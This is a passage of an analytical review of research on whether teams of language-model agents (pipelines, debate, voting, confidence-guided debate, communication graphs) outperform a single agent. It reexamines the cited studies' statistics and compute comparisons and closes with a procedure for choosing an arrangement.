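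GPT-4o may have repaired so little because about three quarters of the errors it received came from another copy of GPT-4o. A copy of the same model is likely to make the same mistake again. Most of the errors Claude received also came from GPT-4o, and Claude answered these questions better. Running Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three models, at all three stages improved accuracy little over a single call. It rose from 92.4% to 93.5% on AGIEval and from 84.5% to 85.2% on logic questions, and stayed at 99.2% on programming questions.

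On the programming questions, a pipeline of three Claude agents scored 61.4% with simple handoffs and 97.6% with structured ones. Nearly all of this gain came from the first call, since the planners in the structured pipelines were right 96.1% of the time before any handoff. Barrak credits the structured handoffs, but the new prompt may have raised the score by producing answers that the program could read.

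### What a later stage needs

A stage can repair an error only if it can recognise it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed known errors through a four-stage pipeline. A researcher agent copied figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures just after the first stage. GPT-4o, also without access to the filings, detected 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's.

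A wrong cost figure may look odd in a list of numbers but much more convincing once a growth rate and an explanation depend on it. But some of the decline in detection may be harmless, because GPT-4o could not detect a false figure that a later agent had left out. In a second experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 39% of the false figures were gone by the final report.

That experiment also tested a program that compared figures with reference data. With a check after every stage, 16.2% of the errors survived. With a single check at the end, 58.4% survived, almost as many as the 60.7% without any check. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But their final check could only report errors, while the earlier checks passed corrections to the next agent. A final check that sent the report back for correction might have left far fewer errors.

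The case for checking early is stronger. The check after the first stage caught 75.4% of the errors, and all the checks together caught 76.9%. But reports with these checks scored 3.93 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.44 for reports with a final check, mainly because agents sometimes removed a flagged figure without inserting the right one.

Repeated editing can also damage a document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that last spring's frontier models degraded documents by 25% on average over 20 interactions, or about 1.4% per interaction if the damage built up at a constant rate. Python files were an exception, which 17 of 19 models handled without loss. The experiment used one model at a time, but a pipeline stage that rewrites a whole document runs the same risk. If the stage returns only its changes and a program applies them, less text is exposed to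 accidental damage.

A later stage should receive the original question and the evidence, not only the previous agent's output. It also needs a way to check the answer, such as a lookup, a calculation or a test. Without these, it can judge only whether the answer looks plausible, so it rarely fixes errors and may still make a correct answer wrong.

### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela give a general reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a pipeline. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context, including its earlier reasoning, and $M$ a message that an agent writes from $C$ for the next agent. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much knowing $C$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. The argument has three steps:

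1. The agent writes $M$ from $C$, perhaps with some randomness that has nothing to do with $Y$. Anyone who already has $C$ therefore learns nothing more about $Y$ from $M$.
2. It follows that $I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$. This is the data-processing inequality.
3. As in Ao and colleagues' proof, a predictor that has $C$ could write $M$ itself, so the lowest possible error rate given $C$ is no higher than it is given $M$.

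Suppose four spacers are equally likely to be the right one, and the context identifies it. The context then contains two bits of information about the answer. A message that only narrows the choice to the two thin spacers contains one bit, and the next agent can do no better than guess between them.

Like Ao and colleagues' result, the inequality concerns the best possible predictor, which limits what it implies about real pipelines. The number 8,633 already determines its prime factors, so a message reading "89 × 97" adds no new information, but it saves the next agent a lot of work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi draws the same distinction and concludes that theory alone cannot settle whether debate or repeated sampling does better at equal tokens. Tran and Kiela's proof also doesn't include the token budget, so the inequality would still hold for a team with ten times the compute.

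The argument also assumes that the next agent sees only the message. If that agent also reads $C$, no information is lost, because $C$ and $M$ together contain exactly as much information about $Y$ as $C$ alone. New evidence from a lookup or a test can add information. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) proves a similar result for repeated rounds. Rounds that read only earlier outputs cannot gain information about the evidence, but a stage with direct access to the evidence can.

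Tran and Kiela themselves relax the assumption that a model uses its context perfectly. A model that overlooks passages in a long document in effect works from a degraded version of $C$. A message that another agent wrote from the intact document may contain more information about the answer than this degraded version does, so the inequality no longer favours either system.

In their own experiment, every agent in the pipeline received the original question, the full plan and the earlier outputs. The published prompts contain no documents, so all the agents apparently answered from what the same model had learned in training. The pipeline therefore started with everything the single agent had. If it does worse, the reason must be how the agents used the information, which the data-processing argument doesn't cover.

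### One agent against five teams

Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and from the part of MuSiQue in which each answer requires a chain of four facts. The single agent competed with five teams:

- **Pipeline:** a planner lists the steps, one agent carries out each step in order, and an aggregator gives the answer.
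- **Parallel subtasks:** a planner splits the question into independent parts, and an aggregator combines the results.
- **Parallel roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all read the whole question, and an aggregator combines their output.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and criticise each other, and a judge picks an answer.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer separately, and a judge picks an answer.

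The table gives average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and dataset, for each cap on thinking tokens.

| System | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.290 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.421 | 0.427 | 0.426 |
| One agent, prompted to think longer | 0.337 | 0.366 | 0.397 | 0.420 | 0.425 | 0.424 |
| Pipeline | 0.364 | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.389 | 0.386 | 0.387 |
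| Parallel subtasks | 0.322 | 0.342 | 0.369 | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.399 |
| Parallel roles | 0.363 | 0.365 | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.417 | 0.423 |
| Debate | 0.370 | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.403 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Ensemble | 0.280 | 0.310 | 0.333 | 0.372 | 0.411 | 0.420 |

Raising the token cap from the smallest setting to the largest improved the pipeline's accuracy by 2 points and the single agent's by almost 14. The pipeline was ahead at 100 tokens, but that cap leaves a single agent little room to reason, and the Gemini models exceeded it. At 10,000 tokens, the pipeline trailed the single agent by 2.4 points on FRAMES and 5.5 on MuSiQue.

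Parallel roles, debate and the ensemble nearly matched the single agent at the largest cap. However, the budgets only set a maximum, and these teams used several times as many thinking tokens as the single agent, so a near tie still favours the single agent. These are averages across models, and individual results differed. On MuSiQue at the largest cap, debate beat the single agent by 45.8% to 42.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro but lost by 36.0% to 41.7% with DeepSeek. The experiment didn't test a plain majority vote.

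The published confidence intervals are much too narrow. For Qwen's single agent on MuSiQue at the largest cap, the interval runs from 0.268 to 0.276, although sampling error on 1,175 questions should be about ±0.025. The error analysis is a better test because it pairs the two systems by question. At 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly as a single agent but not as a pipeline, and 72 as a pipeline but not as a single agent. For Qwen, the counts were 96 and 60. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.0002 for Gemini and p ≈ 0.004 for Qwen).

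Tran and Kiela also ran five Gemini versions on MuSiQue with unlimited thinking. The single agent led 34.7% to 30.8% with Gemini 2 Flash, but by no more than 0.3 points with each of the other four, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview (49.1% to 48.9%).

### Where the answers went wrong

In the error analysis, Gemini 2.5 Flash considered about ten people, places or other entities per question as a pipeline and about five as a single agent. On questions that only the pipeline got right, the correct answer appeared in the pipeline's thinking 41.7% of the time and in the single agent's 12.5% of the time, so the wider search probably helped.

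In the 124 cases that only the single agent got right, the pipeline had often drifted from the question. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the pipeline's thinking but not in its final answer. The single agent made this mistake in 9 of the 72 cases that only the pipeline got right. Some of these answers may have been candidates the model mentioned and rejected, but others look like correct states that were later spoiled, which is the error $e$ describes.

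The prompts may have made such errors harder to repair. The pipeline's aggregator received the question and the step outputs with an instruction not to solve the question itself, so it had little opportunity to fix a wrong answer, though it could still lose a correct one. In debate, the critic's prompt as published contains the opponent's answer but not the question. If the critics saw nothing else, debate did surprisingly well, and adding the question might have improved its results.

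### Corrupted thinking

To test what happens when an agent uses its context badly, Tran and Kiela corrupted the thinking text that Qwen had generated and then let it answer. These are the results on MuSiQue with a cap of 1,000 tokens:

| Thinking text | One agent | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% masked | 23.4% | 22.1% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 30% replaced by random tokens | 24.3% | 21.7% |
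| 70% replaced by random tokens | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The pipeline overtook the single agent under heavy masking and heavy replacement. Its lead under masking was about 13 questions, which could easily be chance. Its lead under replacement, about 29 questions, is more convincing, though it is the largest of several comparisons.

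The corruption affected only the model's own thinking. It left the question intact and apparently also spared the outputs that agents passed to one another, so the pipeline kept clean intermediate results while the single agent lost most of its work. With 70% of its thinking replaced, the single agent scored 20.0%, the same as with a 100-token cap. The experiment is therefore evidence that written intermediate results protect against damaged reasoning, but it does not test how agents handle long or confusing documents.

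### Long tasks and fresh contexts

Anchan and Sen (2026) tested long contexts more directly in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. The small open model gpt-oss-20b had to keep a running balance through a ledger of up to 100 transactions, some of which referred back to earlier ones. A single agent worked through the ledger in one growing conversation. In the pipeline, a fresh agent took over every five transactions, starting from a note with the balance and recent entries.

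| Transactions | Correct final balance, one agent | Correct final balance, pipeline | Output tokens, one agent | Output tokens, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. At 100 transactions, the pipeline wrote about as much as the single agent and read only a tenth as much, so extra compute cannot explain its lead there. On shorter ledgers, it wrote much more than the single agent, mostly in notes.

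Anchan and Sen also calculate when a handoff is worth its cost. They measure loss as minus the logarithm of the probability of success, so that the losses of successive steps add up. Suppose each token of context adds $\lambda$ to a step's loss, each step adds $k$ tokens, a note has $s$ tokens, and a handoff costs $h$ in lost information. Starting a fresh agent at every step then pays off when the number of steps exceeds

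$$\frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

With $h = 0.02$, $\lambda = 0.000005$, $k = 400$ and $s = 300$, that is 21.5 steps. For a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, which is four to five here. If context does no harm, $\lambda$ is zero and handoffs never help, which agrees with Tran and Kiela's conclusion for an agent that uses its context perfectly.

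The formulas are useful for planning, but their inputs are hard to measure. For the ledger, a version of this model put the break-even point at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range from 6 to 27, but the experiment did not test ledgers shorter than 20 transactions. The benefit comes from the fresh context, so a single agent that regularly replaced its history with a note should gain as much.

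A handoff does the least harm when the note can contain everything the next step needs. Anchan and Sen describe a system that solved a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. Each step received the positions of all the disks, and the system voted on every move.

Stronger models seem to need fresh contexts less. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, gave agents the same subtasks with either the full history or a short message from the previous agent. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when agents received the short message instead of the full history.

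| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Travel plans, hard constraints | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

The household tasks need little more than an object's location, which fits easily into a message. But when Yu and colleagues removed the object's location and state from the message, Qwen2.5-7B's success fell only from 54.5% to 53.0%, so most of its gain must have come from no longer reading the history. A travel plan has to satisfy a budget and other constraints across all its parts, and the strongest model did much better at travel planning with the full history. Even on the household tasks, Qwen3.5-27B scored slightly higher as an ordinary single agent, with no imposed subtasks, than as a pipeline (90.3% against 89.5%).

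## Debate with voting: what critique adds to a vote

In a debate with voting, counting the agents' first drafts gives the result of an independent vote, and counting their final answers gives the result of the debate. The difference between the two results is the effect of critique. Unless the agents hold different facts, critique is worth the extra compute only if it changes wrong answers more often than right ones.

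### Why more votes stop helping

Suppose each agent answers two-option questions correctly 70% of the time. If the chance is 70% on every question and the agents err independently, a majority vote among five is right 83.7% of the time, and a large enough team is almost always right. Now suppose a fifth of the questions contain a trap. An agent is right 10% of the time on those and 85% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%.

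| | One agent | Vote among 5 | Vote among 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance on every question | 70% | 83.7% | nearly 100% |
| A fifth of the questions are traps | 70% | 78.0% | 80.0% |

The traps make the agents' errors correlated. Each agent is wrong on 30% of questions, but if one agent is wrong, the chance that another is wrong too rises to 60%. Adding voters cannot raise accuracy above 80%, because more voters make the wrong answer more likely to win on trap questions. Copies of one model are likely to share such traps.

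Even so, at least one of five agents is right on 41% of the trap questions. If critique could spread correct minority answers without overturning correct majorities, debate would be more accurate than a vote of any size.

### An urn of answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, in a simple model of debate, critique does not make agents more likely to answer correctly on average. Each agent in the model has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

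This is a version of Pólya's urn, in which a drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour. In an example with three agents, each has an urn with two balls marked "thin spacer" (the right answer) and one marked "thick spacer". Each agent draws a ball, announces the answer and puts the ball back. Every agent then adds three balls to its urn, one for each announced answer.

| Right answers announced | Probability | Urn afterwards | Belief in the right answer |
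|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | 5 thin, 1 thick | 5/6 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4 thin, 2 thick | 4/6 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 3 thin, 3 thick | 3/6 |
| 0 | 1/27 | 2 thin, 4 thick | 2/6 |

The average belief after the round is

$$\frac{8 \times 5 + 12 \times 4 + 6 \times 3 + 1 \times 2}{27 \times 6} = \frac{2}{3},$$

exactly what it was before. The same holds for any urn. If an agent has total weight $W$ and belief $p$, and reads $n$ answers that are each right with probability $p$, its expected new belief is $(pW + pn)/(W + n) = p$. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a *martingale*.

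The proof requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This is true of identical agents that all read one another, but it can fail when agents are connected in a line or a ring and see different answers.

The theorem applies to one agent's belief, so the accuracy of the vote can still change. In the urn example, a vote on the first answers is right 74.1% of the time, and a vote after one round of debate is right 72.4% of the time. If only one of the three balls were right, debate would raise the vote's accuracy from 25.9% to 27.6%. Debate in this model adds a random element that all the agents share, which slightly lowers the vote's accuracy when most of them are right and slightly raises it when most are wrong.

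Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote becomes reliable as the team grows, provided the right answer is the one agents are most likely to give. The proof therefore doesn't cover trap questions, where a wrong answer is the most likely one. The guarantee is also weak for small teams. For five agents that are each right with probability 0.6, one version gives a lower bound of 9.5% on the chance that the vote is right, while the actual chance is 68.3%.

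The model's most important simplification is that it leaves out the content of arguments, so a sound proof and a lucky guess each add one ball to the urn. Critique could help if agents can tell the two apart, but only experiments can establish whether they can.

### Five voters against five debaters

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, and separately five of Llama 3.1 8B, on seven benchmarks. The vote won on average, by 76.9% to 73.8% with Qwen and by 72.4% to 69.3% with Llama, when the debate had two rounds. It needed five calls per question, and the debate needed fifteen. Splitting the benchmarks shows where the lead came from:

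| | Qwen, arithmetic and GSM8K | Qwen, other five | Llama, arithmetic and GSM8K | Llama, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 84.3% | 67.2% | 73.6% | 57.4% |
| Vote | 96.5% | 69.1% | 88.2% | 66.1% |
| Debate, two rounds | 82.3% | 70.3% | 80.7% | 64.7% |
| Debate, five rounds | 75.2% | 68.6% | 81.5% | 62.1% |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 87.2% | 67.8% | 83.2% | 64.6% |

With Qwen, the vote's whole lead comes from the two mathematical benchmarks, and on the other five the two-round debate was slightly ahead. (Sparse debate, in which agents read only their neighbours, dates from 2024, when Yunxuan Li and colleagues proposed it to save tokens. Here it did about as well as full debate and also lost to the vote on average.)

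The mathematical results depend heavily on how a program finds an agent's final answer. With the extraction method that Du and colleagues used, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and the vote scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%. Some published gains from debate may therefore come from agents writing answers in later rounds that the program can extract more easily.

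The new format may not have solved the problem completely. Qwen2.5-32B alone scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, below the smaller 7B model's 87.1%, yet a vote among five of the 32B model's answers scored 94.3%. Unreadable answers would explain this pattern, because a vote still works when one or two of the five answers can't be read.

Choi and colleagues tested the martingale directly by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds, which they describe as essentially flat. With Qwen, it moved by about a percentage point or less on four benchmarks but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The measurements also seem to begin after the first exchange of answers. In arithmetic, the first is 54.0%, compared with 81.4% for a lone agent, so the biggest change may have happened before tracking began. The theorem does not predict that drop, whether it reflects bad advice or unreadable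 answers.

Voting and debate scored closer together with stronger models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% with a two-round debate on GSM8K. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods differed by at most 1.6 points on all four benchmarks tested.

Finally, Choi and colleagues tried to keep debaters from abandoning good answers. In one version, an agent whose answer matched the previous majority kept it. In another, agents adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both changes made the debate more like a vote and raised Qwen's two-round average to about 76.3%, still just below the plain vote, with three times as many calls.

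### Giving confident answers more weight

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that every answer counts equally. Its agents state a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. Reinforcement learning trains them to state it accurately and to use other agents' confidence when they revise their answers.

In the urn example, suppose a right answer now adds two balls and a wrong one adds one. The expected belief in the right answer then rises in one round from 0.667 to 0.736. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief rises in this way whenever confident answers are more likely to be right. On a trap question, however, the wrong answers may be the confident ones, and debate would then lower the expected belief in the right answer. This can happen on a particular question even when calibration is good across the whole benchmark.

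Their other change affects only the first answers. The program samples ten drafts and starts the debate with the five that contain the most distinct answers. This keeps rare correct answers in the debate, but it discards information about how common each answer was. If seven of the ten drafts agree on the right answer and the other three are wrong in different ways, the selected five include all three wrong drafts and only two right ones, whereas a vote among all ten would have chosen the right answer.

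The table gives the average change relative to a five-answer vote over the eight reported scores, in percentage points.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | −3.6 | −1.6 |
| Diverse first answers | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Trained confidence | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Both | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Diverse first answers, training without confidence | +0.5 | +1.2 |

The last row is a useful control because its agents also learned to combine answers. Confidence apparently adds one to two points beyond that. But compute was far from equal, since the full system makes thirty calls per question, ten for drafts and twenty for revisions, while the vote makes five. The vote also used the untrained model, so some of the gain may come from training that would have helped voters too. The right baseline would be a vote among thirty answers from the trained model.

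### Correct answers that the vote misses

A debate can only rescue a minority answer if somebody gives it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, call the questions on which at least one agent is right but the vote is wrong *recoverable headroom*. They divide a debate's gain over the vote on the first answers into three parts:

$$\text{gain} = \text{recovered} + \text{newly correct} - \text{damaged}.$$

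One of their teams answered 300 questions. The first vote was right on 217, and at least one agent had the right answer on 35 of the others. Debate corrected 16 of those 35, along with 2 questions that no agent had answered correctly at first, but it also changed 6 correct answers to wrong ones. The net gain was 12 questions, or 4 percentage points.

To increase the headroom, Zhao and colleagues made hundreds of agents by adding small random changes to one model's weights. They picked four that tended to succeed on different questions, using known answers or, when there were none, agreement within the pool. They compared a vote over 20 answers per question with the debate after its third round, when its four agents had written 16. The numbers of answers roughly match, but this comparison doesn't count the text the debaters read.

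Their published average gives a subject with 60 questions as much weight as a mathematics test with 739. Pooling all 1,685 questions changes the picture:

| | Qwen3-4B, published average | Qwen3-4B, pooled | OLMo-3-7B, published average | OLMo-3-7B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 20 | 71.6% | 78.6% | 58.2% | 70.3% |
| Plain debate | 74.8% | 80.6% | 60.1% | 70.7% |
| Debate among selected variants (no labels) | 76.2% | 80.8% | 61.5% | 69.7% |

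Debate keeps a lead of about two points with Qwen, but there is almost no difference with OLMo. Of the 33 questions that plain debate gained with Qwen, 12 came from one 60-question subject on morality. Debate scored 50.0% on that subject in the main run but averaged 67.7% in five later runs that varied by only about 1.5 points, so the main run's scores on it look unreliable. Excluding that subject reduces the lead to 1.3 points.

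This is still better for debate than the earlier results, and one of Zhao and colleagues' tests suggests why. In cases where agents had disagreed, they showed the model either correct or incorrect reasoning, matched for length and with every stated answer removed. The correct reasoning moved the model further towards the right answer in all four combinations of model and dataset. An agent that only counted other agents' answers would not respond to this difference in reasoning.

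The ability to judge arguments may depend on the model. In the same work, Qwen3-4B gained from debate but the older Qwen2.5-3B did not. The agents that scored below the vote in Choi and colleagues' main experiment also belonged to the older generation. Even a model that gains overall can fail on a particular task. On a set of competition mathematics problems, OLMo's four teams ended below their own first vote, although a minority of agents had started with the correct answer on 3 to 6% of the questions.

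### When the majority wins the argument

Zhu and colleagues cite several studies, including Wynn and colleagues (2025), that found debate can do worse than a simple vote, especially over many rounds. This can happen when a wrong majority persuades a correct minority to give in, as may have happened on the oil question in the forecasting study.

Zhao and colleagues recorded every round, which makes the loss visible. These are averages over five benchmarks and four kinds of team:

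| | First answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote is right | 76.1% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| At least one agent is right | 84.0% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| All agents agree | 66.5% | 72.1% | 86.1% | 91.7% | 95.8% |

Nearly all the gain comes from the first exchange. After that, the agents mostly converge, and correct answers disappear from the discussion and the vote does not improve. The baseline is a vote among only four answers, so the two-point gain was not measured at equal compute.

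In the plain debates, the first vote was right on about 76% of the questions, and the correct majority then lost in 5% of those cases. Another 7% of the questions had a correct minority, which prevailed about 53% of the time. Each kind of reversal affected roughly 4% of all questions, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

An experiment by Choi and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on what protecting correct answers better could achieve. They used the answer key to freeze any agent as soon as it gave the right answer, which raised Qwen's score on formal logic after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%. Some of that improvement is luck, because an agent that keeps guessing among four options will eventually pick the right one, and a real debate has no answer key to stop it there.

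### Consulting a peer only when unsure

If critique damages right answers, one remedy is to critique only the answers that lack confidence. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) do this in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. A leader agent first answers alone, and the program checks the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its final answer. If they indicate confidence, the answer stands. Otherwise a peer challenges it and the leader revises. If the leader is still unsure, it consults a supportive peer and, as a last resort, an expert.

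This design abandons the symmetry behind the martingale, since only the leader reads others and it does so only on selected questions. Yoa and colleagues also prove that the method improves on a lone agent, but the proof assumes that a correct peer raises the leader's accuracy and that incorrect peers do no harm on average. Those are the points in dispute, so the evidence has to come from the experiments. Here are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

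| | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote among 7 | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate, 3 agents and 2 rounds | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Leader with occasional help | 87.2% | 1,100 |
| Vote among 5 such leaders | 88.0% | 5,400 |

The last row has nearly the same token count as the seven-answer vote, so it is the closest to a compute-matched comparison among these replies. The lead is 1.6 points, or eight questions. Yoa and colleagues repeated the single-leader test three times with the peers in random order, and accuracy ranged from 86.6% to 87.2%. That is fairly stable, but the vote has only one reported run.

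The saving in tokens is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. A leader matched the accuracy of the seven-answer vote using about a fifth of the tokens, because most questions went to only one agent. The confidence signal also worked as intended. In tests with two models, answers with the highest token probabilities were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for those with the lowest.

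GPT-4.1 mini alone scored 73.0% on MATH-500, which mixes difficulty levels, but 79.8% on a set containing only the hardest level. Grading errors, such as missed or misread answers, could explain this reversal. If so, a peer's review might improve the format of the answers as much as the mathematics.

### Five communication graphs under one vote

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compared five networks but, unlike *Corrupting Ties*, used the same decision rule for all of them. The agents answered independently, debated, passed answers along a chain, communicated through a hub or formed a tree, and in every case the most common final answer won.

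Teams using the best graph for each of five benchmarks averaged 65.2%. A trained program that chose among the five graphs' answers to each question reached 67.2%, but this requires running all five graphs. A vote with that much compute might have gained as much.

The study is mainly about whether the size of a majority is a good guide to its reliability. The urn example shows why communication can make it a worse guide. Before the debate, all three agents agree a third of the time and are right in 89% of those cases. After one round, they agree 39% of the time and are right in 85% of those cases. Agreement becomes more common but less reliable because each agent's answer now depends partly on the others' luck.

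Huang and colleagues found that the winning answer's share of the vote can understate or overstate its chance of being correct. When agents answered GSM8K questions independently, the winning answer was correct more often than its vote share suggested, because wrong answers were scattered and even a modest plurality was usually right. When agents in a chain answered TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, large majorities were right less often than their size suggested. Across all the benchmarks and graphs, vote share differed from accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points.

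A simple adjustment to the vote share, based on questions with known answers, reduced the average gap to 7 points. But it hardly helps to tell right majorities from wrong ones, because it gives all majorities of the same size about the same confidence. To tell them apart, Huang and colleagues compared each team's answers with those the same agents gave without communicating. Given one right and one wrong team answer, their method gave the right one more confidence 83.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the raw vote share.

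In the same study, whether two agents succeeded and failed on the same questions depended more on the communication structure than on whether they ran the same model. Agents that read each other's answers before voting may therefore not vote independently, even if they run different models.

### Critique of open-ended work

A program can't count votes among software designs, so the value of critique has to be judged by whether it produces a better document. Kanamarlapudi and K (2026), in *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*, compared 12 arrangements on eight design tasks with five repetitions each. That makes 480 runs, but they report 520. The extra 40 would be enough for a thirteenth arrangement, such as a baseline. GPT-OSS 120B, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the designs on 12 criteria.

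An arrangement with adversarial prompting, in which the critic had to demand a rewrite instead of a patch, scored highest, with 4.637 out of 5. Cross-model review, in which one model writes the design and another reviews it, came second with 4.606. All three graders ranked cross-model review second, while the adversarial arrangement's first place is based on their combined score.

With about 40 runs for each arrangement, a difference of 0.031 would be distinguishable from chance only if scores within an arrangement had a standard deviation below about 0.07, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The combined score gives the two Claude models four-fifths of the weight, so a bias they share could decide a close ranking.

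Both results have plausible explanations. A writer told to rewrite can abandon a bad structure that a patch would leave in place. A reviewer that uses a different model may notice mistakes that the writer's model tends to repeat, as in Barrak's revising pipeline. But a rewrite may also be longer, which could raise its score with model graders. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving a single agent the same number of tokens to rewrite its own design and holding every design to the same length.

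## Choosing an arrangement for a given task

The choice of an arrangement should start with a single agent, because it usually costs least and its failures show what a team would have to fix. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Measure one agent, including a version that checks its own work.
2. Find out whether the knowledge is split among agents or too large for one context.
3. Find out whether parts of the task can proceed at the same time.
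4. Find out whether anything can check the answers.
5. Set the latency limit and drop the arrangements that exceed it.
6. Pilot the remaining candidates against a vote with the same compute.

### One agent first

The single agent should answer each question several times. If it sometimes gets the hard questions right, a vote or a selector will have correct answers to choose from. If it always fails in the same way, more copies will probably fail too.

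A single agent that stops too early can appear to need a team. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a main agent that could run up to 20 subagents at once. Each built whole programs, which were graded by hidden tests. On one hard task, a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. The agents could run the original program. With a short instruction to probe that program before writing code and check against it before finishing, the single agent passed 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone and gained only 2 points from subagents, so a team that helps one model may be unnecessary for its successor.

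Letting a single agent think more is another alternative to using a team. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), agents built 50 web applications from written specifications. Each application's score was the share of interface tests it passed. A team's lead agent could run five subagents at once.

| Model and reasoning effort | Score, one agent / team | Cost per app, one agent / team | Minutes, one agent / team |
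|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% / 84.9% | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12.4 / 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% / 90.4% | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38.4 / 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% / 91.2% | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20.3 / 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% / 93.2% | $23.77 / $122 | 74.7 / 174.1 |

Only the 7.3-point gain in the first row is statistically significant, and that team cost 2.5 times as much as the single agent. Linear interpolation between the single agent's two settings gives a score of about 83.5% at the team's cost of $3.07, close to the team's 84.9%, so spending the same money on more thinking by the single agent might have produced nearly the same improvement. But by the same interpolation, the single agent would have taken about 26 minutes, compared with 12 for the team.

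### Knowledge, parallel work and checking

The hidden-facts experiments suggest that one agent should get all the facts if they fit into one prompt. Otherwise, a shared store for facts is worth considering, with each agent assigned a share of the reading if there is too much for one.

A long task can also fill an agent's context with its own past work. Lyu and colleagues kept agents working on three hard programs until a large time budget ran out. They compared one resumed conversation with a chain of fresh sessions that inherited only the code. The fresh sessions made faster early progress on all three programs with both models tested. With the newer model, they also finished clearly ahead on one program. Restarting a single agent is therefore worth trying before adding others.

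In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that how a team compared with a single agent depended heavily on whether parts of the task could be done in parallel. On financial questions, a single agent searched news and company filings one after another and succeeded 34.9% of the time. When an orchestrator assigned regulation, filings and operations to separate agents, success rose to 63.1%. In PlanCraft, where agents craft objects in Minecraft, the orchestrator's team scored 28.2%, compared with 56.8% for the single agent. To craft a wall, for example, an agent must look up the recipe, move the materials and then craft, and each step depends on the one before. The orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory.

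Part of a task is probably suitable for delegation if someone can specify its input and output in advance. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Even well-separated parts have to fit together afterwards. Late in the extended runs by Lyu and colleagues, the team overtook the single agent at equal cost, unless the team's code broke.

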